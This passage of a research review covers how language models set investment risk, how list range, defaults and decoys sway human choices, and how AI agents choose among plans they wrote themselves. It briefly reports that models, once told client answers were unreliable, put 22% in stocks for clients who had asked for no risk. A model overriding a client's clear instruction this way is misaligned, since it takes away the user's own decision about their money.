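If the answer moves by one level, the adviser's estimate of the person's attitude should move by a third of a level. By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times as strongly as they should have. The calculation treats all the change as error, and assumes that a model's response to an answer described as very reliable shows how it would treat the person's true attitude. If the answers were much more reliable, with a correlation of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the standard and the other six models would overreact by 30% to 50%.

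Because the models gave only a percentage of stocks, the study has no data on which securities they would leave out. In the invented example, changing the broad fund's share by 24 to 35 percentage points changes the portfolio's standard deviation by about 4 to 6 points. Keeping the share at 60% but replacing the fund with the three technology stocks changes it by 8.4 points. The unmeasured choice of securities could therefore affect risk more than the swings in stock percentage that Bakshi and colleagues measured.

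In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 each answer a broker's questionnaire 100 times as individual investors. GPT-4o had the highest average score for risk tolerance, 24.7, compared with 20.0 for Gemini and 19.7 for Llama. The researchers did not ask the models to propose investments, so the results don't show which investments the models would omit or how they would weight the others. However, Cho and colleagues note that an investor's profile normally determines which assets an adviser includes or excludes.

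When the researchers described the investor only as having below-average wealth, the scores fell to between 7 and 13, and with above-average wealth they rose to about 30. These models evidently associate wealth with risk-taking when given little other information. Ross and Lo's results suggest that much of this association disappears from the advice once the client also states a risk tolerance.

### Willingness and capacity to bear risk

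Willingness to take risk is how much uncertainty a person is prepared to accept, while capacity is how large a loss they could bear without serious harm to their life or plans. Suppose two 30-year-olds each have $10,000 to invest and call themselves aggressive investors. One has a year's living expenses saved separately, and the other will need the $10,000 for rent in six months. If both put everything in a broad fund that falls by 30%, each loses $3,000, but only the second is left short of rent.

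There is a good case for following an investor's stated risk tolerance, because people are entitled to decide how much uncertainty they want, and an adviser who overrides that choice may be imposing another taste. Ross and Lo report that a later study by Fieberg and co-authors, with 32 models and 64 investor profiles, treated the models' reliance on stated tolerance as broadly appropriate. In modern portfolio theory, a person's attitude to risk determines how much of a diversified mix of risky assets they should hold. Human advice is not a clear standard for judging the models. Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which a model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated tolerance as human advice, but they also cite evidence that human advisers often give similar portfolios to very different clients.

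To make the models depend less on clients' answers to the risk question, Bakshi and colleagues warned them that the answers were unreliable. Most of the advice became steadier, but the models now advised clients who had said they would take no financial risk to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. That might be an improvement for clients who had answered by mistake, but it disregarded a clear instruction from those who meant what they said.

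Ross and Lo reply that an adviser must assess a person's capacity to bear losses as well as their willingness, and the legal rules on suitable advice also require both. The most reasonable way to combine the two is to treat capacity as a limit on risk. A person who could afford large losses may still choose to avoid them, but willingness to lose the rent money does not make the loss affordable. On this view, a model should usually accept a cautious answer and check a bold one against the person's savings, debts and need for cash.

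Asking clients about inconsistent answers can limit the effect of mistakes. In a scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues, the client gave an answer one level away from an earlier one, which changed the recommended share of stocks by an average of 33.5 percentage points. When the adviser asked about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the average change fell to 1.9 points. When the client confirmed that their attitude had changed, the advice still fully reflected the new answer. Real clients are less clear than scripted ones, and a client who confirms a bold answer may still lack the capacity for that much risk.

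Neither willingness nor capacity to take risk justifies a narrow choice of securities. Yet in *Biased echoes*, the share of money in the most heavily traded stocks was as low as 0.7% for investors willing to take few risks and as high as 38% for those willing to take many. An investor who wants more risk can usually get it by moving money from savings into the broad fund. In the invented example, the three technology stocks add risk but no expected gain, so they make sense only for someone who wants more risk than the fund can provide and cannot borrow to buy more of it.

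In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study with 64 participants, people seemed not to notice how good the advice they received was. They were more satisfied with AI advisers with an extroverted manner, and trusted them more, even though those advisers gave worse advice.

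## How people choose from the options they are shown

Experiments suggest that how attractive an option looks depends partly on what is listed beside it. A list can therefore change how much risk someone takes even when it includes the option they would have picked from the full set. The five-option example left out this effect, so a missing option mattered only if the person would have chosen it.

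### The range of the list

In *Prospect Relativity*, Stewart, Chater and colleagues (2003) asked students what 20 gambles were worth to them. Fourteen students wrote down their own figures. Another 16 picked whichever of four amounts was nearest to their own valuation. Half of these students saw only amounts below the first group's average, and the other half saw only amounts above it. For a 60% chance of £200, the low amounts ran from £50 to £80 and the high ones from £100 to £130.

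If people know what this gamble is worth to them, anyone who values it at more than £75 should pick £80 from the low list, and anyone who values it at less than £105 should pick £100 from the high list. Everyone fits at least one of these descriptions. If two similar groups each see one of the lists, the share picking £80 in the first group and the share picking £100 in the second must add up to at least 100%, so at least one share must be half or more. Across the 20 gambles, both shares were clearly below half.

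In *Relativistic financial decisions*, Vlaev, Chater and Stewart (2007) illustrate the size of the effect with a gamble that offered a 50% chance of £200. When people chose its value from £40, £50, £60 and £70, they most often chose £60. When the options ran from £90 to £120, they most often chose £100, which Vlaev and colleagues call a change of almost a factor of two. By the mean-variance formula, the first answer implies a λ of 0.008 and the second implies risk neutrality.

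The effect persisted when Stewart and colleagues spaced the amounts more widely, and when they paid students in a way that rewarded honest valuations. It also appeared when people chose between gambles instead of pricing them. Ninety-one students each picked one gamble to play for a small sum. The full list had ten gambles, from a 50% chance of £50, the riskiest and the one with the highest average payment, to a 95% chance of £5. Of the 30 students who saw all ten, 19 chose a 70% chance of £30 or something safer. Another group saw only the five riskiest gambles. Students with similarly cautious tastes should have taken the 70% gamble, the safest one left, but only 5 of 31 did. A third group saw only the five safest gambles, and 8 of 30 took the riskiest of these, a 75% chance of £25. Of the 30 who saw the full list, 20 had chosen that gamble or a riskier one.

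Because students may have no firm views about invented gambles, Vlaev and colleagues mailed a questionnaire about pensions to 600 working people, and 64 returned it. The respondents chose what percentage of their retirement savings to put into a risky asset. One group chose from a scale of 0% to 100% in steps of ten, another from 0% to 50%, and the third from 50% to 100%. Some questions also showed the likely results. In one, putting 50% into the risky asset gave an average yearly income of £4,500, very probably between £3,250 and £5,000. Putting in everything raised the average to £5,200 and widened the range to £3,000–£6,500.

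In the low group, 85% of choices were below 50%. If people have fixed preferences, those who want less than 50% should choose 50% when they see only the upper half of the scale, because it is the nearest option. At least 85% of the high group's choices should therefore have been for 50%, but only 58% were. Similarly, 41% of the high group's choices were above 50%, and people who want that much risk should choose 50% when they can't have more. At least 41% of the low group's choices should therefore have been for 50%, but only 11% were.

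Each group had only about 20 people, and the choices were hypothetical. The differences between the groups are too large to put down to chance, but the sample was too small to measure them precisely. The three groups gave similar answers to five other measures of their attitude to risk, so it is unlikely that the high group happened to contain bolder people. The scale did not completely override people's preferences, since many in the high group chose the lowest option available.

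Within each group, people's answers to the simple question "How much risk are you prepared to take?" predicted their choices quite well. The correlation between their answers and the percentage they put at risk was 0.64 in the low group, 0.68 in the full group and 0.50 in the high group. Answers to a more elaborate question about gambling with lifetime income predicted little. Vlaev and colleagues conclude that people have a fairly stable sense of how much risk they want, but judge what counts as risky by comparing the options in front of them. So if an AI listed options that were too risky, its more cautious users would still take less risk than its bolder ones, and a researcher who checked only that difference would miss the problem.

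### Position in the list

Stewart and colleagues explain their results with range-frequency theory, which a psychologist, Allen Parducci, developed to describe how people judge magnitudes. Applied to risk, the theory holds that people judge an option by how far it lies between the safest and riskiest options shown, and by how many options rank below it:

perceived risk = c × (rank − 1) / (number of options − 1) + (1 − c) × (risk − lowest risk) / (highest risk − lowest risk)

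The constant c, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much rank counts. The result is always 0 for the safest option listed and 1 for the riskiest, no matter how risky either one is.

In the five-option example, the standard deviations rise in equal steps from A to E. Someone who prefers a perceived risk of one half takes C from the full list, B from a list of A, B and C, and D from a list of C, D and E. The standard deviation of their outcome therefore ranges from $5,000 to $15,000, depending on the list. Someone with a fixed λ of 0.06 would take C every time, since it is on all three lists. If the first person's considered attitude to risk matched that λ, either of the shorter lists would lead them to an option with a certainty equivalent $750 lower than C's.

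How risky an option seems depends on its rank as well as its place in the range. Adding several cautious options between A and B would make C seem riskier by moving it up the ranking, even though it would still be halfway along the range. In *Financial Prospect Relativity* (2007), Vlaev and colleagues varied both the range and the rank of saving and investment options, and both changed what people chose. If the same holds for written advice, an AI that offers four cautious suggestions and one bold one could make a moderate plan look risky.

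People may also read the options as hints. The students may have assumed that a helpful experimenter would offer sensible amounts, and placed themselves a little above or below the middle. Stewart and colleagues note that people's reports of how much television they watch depend on the scale they answer on, but not when researchers tell them the scale is only a trial version. They suggest testing this by offering amounts that people know came from a roulette wheel. If the options then no longer affected people's choices, hints would be the explanation.

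The difference between these explanations matters for advice from an AI. Someone who treats a list as a guide to what people in their position usually do is being reasonable if the list contains that information. A list that reflects only which suggestions are common in training text would mislead them.

Experts may also be influenced by the options they are shown. Stewart and colleagues describe a study in which participants, including mental health professionals, estimated the chance that a patient would harm someone within three years. The average estimate was 44% when the scale ran from 0% to 100% in equal steps, and 12% when most of the options were small probabilities.

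### The compromise effect

In an experiment that Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, people offered two cameras split evenly between one at about $170 and a better one at about $240. When the list also included one at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera. Among those who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the better one rose from 50% to about 72%. If people ranked cameras by fixed preferences, an extra option could take buyers away from the other cameras but could not increase the number who chose any of them.

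Benartzi and Thaler (2002), in *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?*, found the same pattern with risk. They showed members of a university pension plan several investments that differed in the retirement income they might produce. One offered $900 a month for certain, for example, and another an even chance of $1,100 or $800. The investments ran from A, the safest, to D, the riskiest. Lippi (2014), in *Does menu design influence retirement investment choices?*, reports how many people preferred C to the safer B:

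| Investments on the list | Position of C | Share preferring C to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Riskiest | 29% |
| B, C | Riskier of two | 39% |
| B, C, D | Middle | 54% |

Replacing A with D raised the share of people choosing C by 25 percentage points, although neither A nor D changes anything about B or C. An adviser could therefore sell more of C by mentioning D, even if nobody bought D.

Lippi looked for the effect in real decisions, using records from 27 Italian workplace pension funds with 1.73 million members. He left out employees who had made no choice. When a balanced investment line was the riskier of two, 71.4% of members chose it, compared with 75.8% when it was the middle of three. The difference is small but probably understates the effect, because some people who chose the balanced line in the two-line funds would have preferred a riskier one. When a low-risk line was the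 middle of five, 67.0% chose it, compared with 34.9% when it was one of the two middle lines out of four. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment, because each fund serves a different occupation and its members may have different tastes.

The compromise effect can also distort economists' measurements of attitudes to risk. In a common test, people work through an ordered list of choices between lotteries, and economists infer their attitude from the point where they switch from one side to the other. In *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters* (2019), Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues gave such lists to 550 people and found that changing which choices fell in the middle changed the estimated attitudes. When the researchers added a term to their model for people's reluctance to switch far from the middle, the estimates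 no longer depended on the version of the list. An analyst who varies the list can therefore separate people's attitudes to risk from the effect of position.

People's preference for the middle option may have little to do with risk. Stewart and colleagues point out that people also tend to take central items when the choices are identical, such as packets of the same product on a supermarket shelf. An AI that lists an option between two extremes could still change how much risk its users take, simply because that option is in the middle.

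### Splitting money across the funds offered

When people can choose several options at once, the mix of options on the list can also affect how much risk they take. Benartzi and Thaler (2001) found that some people divide their pension savings evenly among the funds their plan offers. Someone who does this with one share fund and one bond fund has half their savings in shares. If the plan adds a second share fund, they have two-thirds in shares, though their attitude to risk hasn't changed. Across a sample of US pension plans, Benartzi and Thaler also found that plans with a larger proportion of share funds had more of their members' money in shares.

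Suppose an AI lists five funds without recommending a mix, and the user puts a fifth of their money in each. If four are broad share funds like the one in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 16%, and the fifth has a fixed return, the portfolio's standard deviation is 12.8%. If only one is a share fund and the other four have fixed returns, the portfolio's standard deviation is 3.2%.

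*Investing for Retirement* (2012) separates this rule into two habits, putting money into every fund on the list and dividing it evenly among the funds one has picked. The second seems much more common. In records of more than 570,000 members of 639 US plans, people typically used fewer than four funds, however many their plan offered, and most divided their money evenly among them. The proportion of share funds on the menu was only marginally related to how much these members held in shares.

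The two findings conflict on how strongly the menu affects risk, but they are consistent on how people divide their money among the funds they pick. Someone who picked three of the five funds at random and split their money evenly would still, on average, hold the same proportion of shares as the menu. Because the relation between menu and risk in the later records is only weak, most savers must have considered what kind of funds they were picking. An AI's user might give this less thought, since a list of five funds in a reply looks more like a finished portfolio than a pension plan's catalogue does.

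People often prefer other portfolios to the ones they build from such menus. In Benartzi and Thaler's 2002 study, as summarized by Logue (2003), members of the university plan rated the retirement incomes they could expect from three portfolios without knowing which was their own. Of these members, 62% rated the plan's median portfolio highest, and only 21% rated their own highest. At a health company, 61% of employees who had turned down a consultant's recommended portfolio preferred it to their own when they saw the likely results. Benartzi and Thaler think people most likely made mistakes when they first chose, though some may have changed their minds since.

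The length of a list also affects what people choose. People took a sure $5, the simplest and safest option, far more often when it came with ten gambles than when it came with two. When the simplest option was instead the riskiest, an even chance of $10 or nothing, people again chose it more often from the longer list, so caution alone does not explain the effect. A long list of complicated suggestions could therefore push a user towards whichever option is easiest to understand, whether that is staying in a job or resigning.

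### Defaults

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published an early set of experiments on defaults in 1988. In one, people imagined inheriting money and chose among shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a very risky one, and two kinds of government bond. Some learned that much of the inheritance was already in one of these investments. They were more likely to choose that investment than those who imagined inheriting cash.

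Pension plans provide larger examples. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a US company that had begun to enrol new employees in its plan unless they opted out. The proportion who joined rose from under half to 86%. Many kept both the default contribution and the default investment, a low-risk money market fund, though few employees had chosen that combination before. Automatic enrolment thus led more people to save, but the default fund kept many of them out of the stock market. The Italian reform that Lippi studied similarly places the savings of employees who make no choice in an option with no investment risk.

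Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) model a default as a point of attraction. They start with the options people would choose without a default, then specify how strongly each possible default pulls people away from each of those options. Field experiments on retirement savings supported the model.

An invented example shows what the model implies for risk. Suppose that, without a default, 40% of people would put 20% of their savings in shares, 40% would put in 60%, and 20% would put in 90%. If 60% becomes the default and draws in half of everyone who would have chosen something else, the average rises only from 50% to 55%, because the bold people who switch partly offset the cautious ones. But three in ten people now hold a portfolio they would not have chosen without the default, and two-thirds of them are cautious people who have tripled the amount they hold in shares.

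Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and estimated an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. The effects varied widely between studies, and the average may be too high because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect.

This publication bias is central to a dispute about nudges, which are changes to how options are presented that don't alter the options or their prices. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data, adjusted for publication bias, and obtained 0.04, too close to zero to be evidence of an average effect. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided the problem by using the results of all trials from two US organisations,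 published or not. Those nudges increased the behaviour they targeted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials from academic journals.

Defaults could still have a strong effect despite the smaller estimates. The pooled studies cover everything from reminder letters to automatic enrolment, so the average could be near zero even if a few of these changes have strong effects, and the two organisations seldom changed defaults. Pension records, which cover real decisions by thousands of people, also support an effect of defaults. The dispute gives more reason to doubt laboratory estimates for subtler changes, such as moving an option up a list. An AI rarely sets a new default when it gives written advice, but it does when it fills in a form or proposes to act unless the user objects.

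### Decoys

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced the decoy effect in 1982. In a simple example, Simonson and Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and a good pen. When they added a clearly worse pen, almost nobody took it, but the share choosing the good pen rose from 36% to 46%. Early studies typically found increases of about ten percentage points.

There is less evidence about risky choices. Stewart and colleagues mention an unpublished experiment by Payne, James Bettman and Simonson in which people chose between two gambles with three possible outcomes each. When the researchers added a third gamble that was worse than the first but not clearly worse than the second, more people chose the first. An AI could produce the same arrangement by accident. Suppose it tells the career changer that they could stay, resign after saving for six months, or resign today with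 no savings. Resigning today is worse than saving first in almost every way, and listing it may make saving first look prudent, even though that is still riskier than staying.

In 2014, two groups of researchers reported that the decoy effect often failed to appear. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when they described options with a few numbers, but it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found it in only a small minority of their many attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only under certain conditions. For example, people must notice that it is worse than one of the other options, and they must not already strongly prefer one of the others.

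The two sides disagree about how much the effect matters outside the laboratory, but their evidence is largely compatible. The effect has been most reliable when options are described in numbers, as gambles and investments usually are. Career advice comes mostly in words, and people often already have strong feelings about the choice. A decoy is therefore more likely to influence someone comparing funds by cost and past returns than someone deciding whether to leave a job.

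### When an AI helps with the choice

An AI that comments on a list could protect people from these effects or make them stronger. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that began as a unit of the British government, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, and reported the results in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The study compared four groups. The first had no AI. The second could choose to consult a version of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. The third had to send the AI at least one message before answering. The fourth had to do the same, but its AI asked questions to make people reflect instead of giving answers.

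Participants imagined subscribing to a magazine, choosing between the online edition for $59 and the print and online editions together for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125. The table shows roughly how many chose the $59 online edition, based on BIT's regression estimates.

| Group | Without the decoy | With the decoy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
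| No AI | 78% | 68% | −10 |
| Could click for the AI | 83% | 65% | −18 |
| Had to message the AI | 85% | 55% | −30 |
| Reflective AI | 81% | 64% | −17 |

In the third group, the decoy's effect was three times as large as without AI, although BIT had expected the AI to weaken it. The AI made people in this group about 7 percentage points more likely to take the cheap option when there was no decoy, and about 13 points less likely when there was one. The decoy effect also increased for people who could click for the AI, by a smaller but statistically significant amount. The increase with the reflective AI could have been due to chance.

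BIT's tests of the AI's answers suggest a reason. Without the decoy, the AI sometimes warned that the expensive subscription was there to distort people's judgment, which BIT considers a misuse of the idea. With the decoy, the AI correctly explained that the print edition was a decoy pushing people towards the bundle, but it still recommended the bundle, calling it "the most logical choice" on a direct comparison.

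The group without AI did not show the classic effect, a rise in the share who chose the bundle. The decoy did draw people away from the cheap option, which implies that some chose the decoy itself, the print edition alone. BIT measured the effect by the fall in the cheap option's share, so part of the change in any group could come from people who chose the decoy.

A more serious problem is that many people gave up when they had to use the AI. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% in the group that had to message the AI and 65% in the reflective group. Those who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this could greatly shrink or even reverse some results, including the one for decoys. Another limitation is that choosing a magazine subscription carries hardly any risk.

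Another part of the trial did involve risk. Participants imagined driving a passenger to the airport by one of two routes. According to an accurate app, 15% of drivers arrived late on the first route and 11% on the second. In the scenario, they took the second route and then learned either that the passenger had caught the flight or that a truck had held them up and the passenger had missed it. Without AI, the share who would take the riskier first route next time was 32 percentage points higher after a missed flight than after a caught one. In the group that had to message the AI, the difference was 10 points.

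The AI was more helpful here because one route was better on the only measure that mattered, and the question included the figures. With the magazines, the best choice depended on how much a person valued the print edition. The AI did not have this information and instead drew a conclusion from the options listed next to each other. Most decisions that people bring to an AI, including the career changer's, are more like the magazine choice.

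BIT wrote all the options itself and changed how many there were, but not their order or how the AI labelled them. In ordinary use, the AI would write the list and then comment on it. If it accidentally includes a decoy or a lopsided range, its comparison of the options may give people another reason to choose what the list already favours.

The benefits and harms did not last beyond the conversation. When participants later chose between gym memberships without any AI, a new decoy had much the same effect in all four groups. This fits a finding by Stewart and colleagues that gambles shown together had large effects on people's choices, while those shown earlier had little or none. In their pooled data from similar experiments, people took the riskier gamble 39% of the time after a pair with high average payments and 41% after a pair with low ones. If conversations with an AI work the same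 way, a user who asks for a second list will judge its options mainly against one another, so a balanced first list will do little to correct a lopsided second one.

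## How AI agents choose among plans they wrote themselves

A person who gets a lopsided list of options from an AI can add one before choosing. But an AI agent, a language model that operates software or spends money to carry out a task, often writes the list, chooses from it and acts before anyone else looks. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents on ordinary websites read the screen, plan several steps, move between pages and commit to a choice. The user bears the consequences, perhaps without ever seeing the alternatives.

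### From goal to action

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to move the shop to a new hosting company by Monday. The agent first turns the request into a goal. "Finished by Monday" and "finished by Monday without losing an order" call for different plans, and the owner mentioned only the deadline. If the agent adopts the first goal, it has no reason to avoid a plan that could take the shop offline for a day.

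The agent then writes candidate plans, such as switching everything over tonight or running the old and new sites side by side for a week. Mode collapse and the other influences on a model's lists also affect which plans it writes, so an unusual plan may never appear.

Next, the agent discards plans that break a rule or look too dangerous. Suppose it drops any plan whose estimated chance of serious failure is above 10%, and its estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A plan with a true chance of 15% will pass only if the agent underestimates that chance by at least 5 points, which happens about 16% of the time. If the agent wrote ten such plans and its errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one passes.

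The agent scores the plans that remain. If it scores them only by their average result, it is risk-neutral, whatever the owner's attitude to risk. It then starts the plan with the best score, checks the result and plans again. Planning again can greatly reduce risk because the agent can abandon a plan that is going badly, unless its first action can't be undone, such as cancelling the old hosting contract.

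As with the minivans missing from the car buyer's list, a better scorer can't choose a plan that the agent never wrote. It can help indirectly, because an agent that sees only low scores can go back and write more plans. But if the list has several decent plans, the agent gets no sign that a better one is missing.

### Why more candidates can mean more risk

An agent can only estimate what each plan is worth. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overrated, and the largest overestimates come from the plans that are hardest to judge.

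Suppose an agent compares five safe plans and five risky ones, all truly worth 0. The errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the safe plans and 3 for the risky ones. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking safe plan scores about 1.16 on average and the best-looking risky plan about 3.49. The table shows how this changes with the number of plans.

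| Plans of each kind | Average score of the best-looking safe plan | Average score of the best-looking risky plan | Chance that a risky plan scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.49 | 87% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.60 | 99.5% |

The agent is equally likely to choose a risky plan or a safe one when it has one of each, but it almost always chooses a risky plan when it has twenty of each. It does this even though it does not prefer risk and gains nothing from taking it. The agent overestimates the value of the plan it chooses, an error decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

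The example assumes that the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. If the agent misjudges all the risky plans in the same way, extra candidates matter less. For instance, if the errors for any two risky plans have a correlation of 0.5, the best-looking of five risky plans scores about 2.47 instead of 3.49.

The example also assumes that risky plans are harder to value, which isn't always true. A coin toss for $100 has widely spread outcomes, but its average is exactly $50. Risky plans are harder to value when an agent simulates each plan a few times and averages the results. The standard deviation of the error is then the standard deviation of the outcomes divided by the square root of the number of simulations. With nine simulations each, plans whose outcomes have standard deviations of 3 and 9 would have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 3, as in the example.

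The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind, and to shrink noisy estimates more:

corrected estimate = average + w × (estimate − average), where w = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the plans' true values and E is the variance of the errors. In the example, all the plans are worth the same, so V and w are 0 and the corrected scores are tied. More realistically, true values might vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which makes w 1/2 for safe plans and 1/10 for risky ones. The best of five risky plans by raw score would then score 3.68 on average but be worth 0.37, while the best of five safe plans would score 1.64 and be worth 0.82. An agent that goes by raw scores would usually take the risky plan and do worse.

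To make this correction, the agent needs to know how large its errors are. It could compare its past scores with how those plans turned out. It could also score the same plan several times, but that would reveal only random errors, not a consistent tendency to score bold plans too high.

Scoring errors can partly offset a generator's caution. Suppose the agent writes nine safe plans and one risky one, again all worth 0. The risky plan will have the highest score about 31% of the time, three times as often as if the agent chose at random. Someone who checked only how often the agent takes risks might think it well balanced. But the agent would choose the risky plan mainly when it had overrated that plan, and it still couldn't choose a better risky plan that was missing from the list.

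### Scores that depend on the rest of the list

The calculations so far treat each plan's score as independent of the other plans, which may be wrong when a model compares several options in one request. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They gave it texts to classify, such as customers' messages to a bank, and measured the odds of the right answer against its strongest rival before and after adding a third option.

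Every kind of added option changed the odds, typically by enough to turn even odds into something between 55:45 and 63:37, depending on the option. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability had an effect. With 255 options on the list, the typical change would turn even odds into about 73:27.

When Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the effect almost disappeared, but the model found the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. An agent that scores its plans one at a time may also gain consistency and lose accuracy. The test involved sorting texts, though, so the result may not hold for choosing among plans.

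Similar options took probability mainly from each other. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, while the paraphrase took about a third of the two wrong options' combined probability. This could matter for an agent that writes several versions of the same cautious plan. If it would give the cautious plan 60% and a bold plan 40%, splitting the 60% evenly among three wordings would leave each with 20% and make the bold plan the most probable single option.

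A decoy should have the opposite effect and help the option it resembles. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found small effects in both directions when language models chose among products. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) found a more consistent effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models chose between two nurses. The first had three years' experience of clinical decisions and six of patient care, and the second had six and three. The decoy was a third nurse with two and five, worse than the first on both counts. Decoys like this made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the first candidate in all six occupations, and GPT-4 in five of the six. Warning the models about the effect did not remove it. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect.

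Newer systems differ in how they respond to decoys. Halimeh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bösch in which decoys changed what shopping agents bought. In Jev, an option similar to the wrong answer lowered the odds of that answer, which rules out a decoy effect in that test. Greater ability does not seem to protect models from misleading descriptions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, report that strong models, including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, often chose a slightly worse option after the researchers added things like false endorsements to it.

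The way an agent scores its options can also change how much risk it takes. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 requests to four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models tended to take the safer of two gambles when asked to choose, but valued the riskier one more highly when asked to price them. The post opens with the example of a business that has two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. Their expected values are $240 and $280, not equal as the post says, so in this example pricing the second lead higher is correct and only choosing the first is cautious. If the general pattern holds for plans, an agent that asks itself which plan is best will act more cautiously than one that puts a dollar value on each plan and takes the highest, even with the same model and the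 same list.

Older tests by Itzhak and colleagues suggest that tuning can make a model prefer certainty. One choice was between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and the other was between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The original GPT-3 chose the $3,000 option equally often in both. A version tuned on instructions and human feedback chose it 67 percentage points more often when it was certain. Newer models may not share this preference, since some are close to risk-neutral in small gambles.

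### Defaults, suggestions and cheap information

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) compared 14 models with people in a game. Each player saw a table of baskets containing different prizes, with the amounts hidden. Players spent points to reveal amounts one at a time, then picked a basket and earned points for its contents.

In the test of defaults, the game offered one basket at the start, which players could accept or decline. In the test of suggestions, it proposed a random basket, either at the start or after the player had made a provisional choice. In the test of highlighting, it deducted 1 point instead of 3 for revealing the amounts of one type of prize, so looking there first was worthwhile only if that prize was valuable enough. The table compares people with the models that clearly differed from them.

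| Measure | People | Models that differed clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the default basket | 88% | 94–100% (seven models) |
| Took a basket suggested after a provisional choice | 25% | 42–77% (many models); 7% and 13% (two models) |
| Looked first at the cheaper prize when it was not the most valuable | 57% | 83–100% (eight models) |

GPT-4o and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in any of the three tests. Their resistance to the default depended partly on how much reasoning they wrote before answering. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time. With medium reasoning, it accepted the default less often than people did, but each game cost about 100 times as much to run.

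Accepting the default was often sensible. People averaged 161 points without defaults and 175 with them, and nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 with defaults. Several models accepted whatever the game offered, but these scores alone would not have revealed it. It became clear in the games with random suggestions, where most models earned less than people did.

The highlighting test may be the most relevant one for an agent that writes its own plans. The agent has to find out about each plan, and some facts are easier to find than others. The new hosting company's price is on its front page, while its record of breakdowns may take an hour to find. An agent that looks mainly at facts that are easy to find would know more about a plan's cost than about its dangers.

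Halimeh and colleagues tested newer models in a simulated grocery shop, where 3,600 agents each bought six products. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each purchase, the agent chose between two similar items. In some versions of the shop, one item was already selected, and in others one was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Agents that ignored these cues would have picked the favoured item half the time across the experiment.

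On average, agents kept the preselected item 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% of the time with a high level of reasoning. But reasoning raised the satisfaction label's success rate from 96% to 98%. Models differed widely. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut the rate of keeping the preselected item from 84% to 48%. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) likewise found that neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably reduced the influence of context on purchases.

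The agents in the grocery shop were more susceptible than the people in the original experiment, but they had little reason to resist, because the user had expressed no preference between the two kinds of tomatoes and a high satisfaction rating is useful information. The result is weaker evidence about cases where a user has clear aims and the default conflicts with them.

Position can also matter. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a test called ACES, in which shopping agents picked a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time. In all these experiments, someone else supplied the options. When an agent writes its own plans, it also decides their order, and it may well write the most familiar one first. If it then favours plans near the top, familiar plans would gain a second advantage. Models' preference for AI-written alternatives could also count against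 a plan the user proposed.

### Sticking with the first plan

An agent's first choice can keep influencing it when it plans again. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play a 100-round game. In each round, the model visited one of two planets, X or Y, in search of gold, and it could see the results of its earlier visits. In one version, each planet had gold on 25% of visits.

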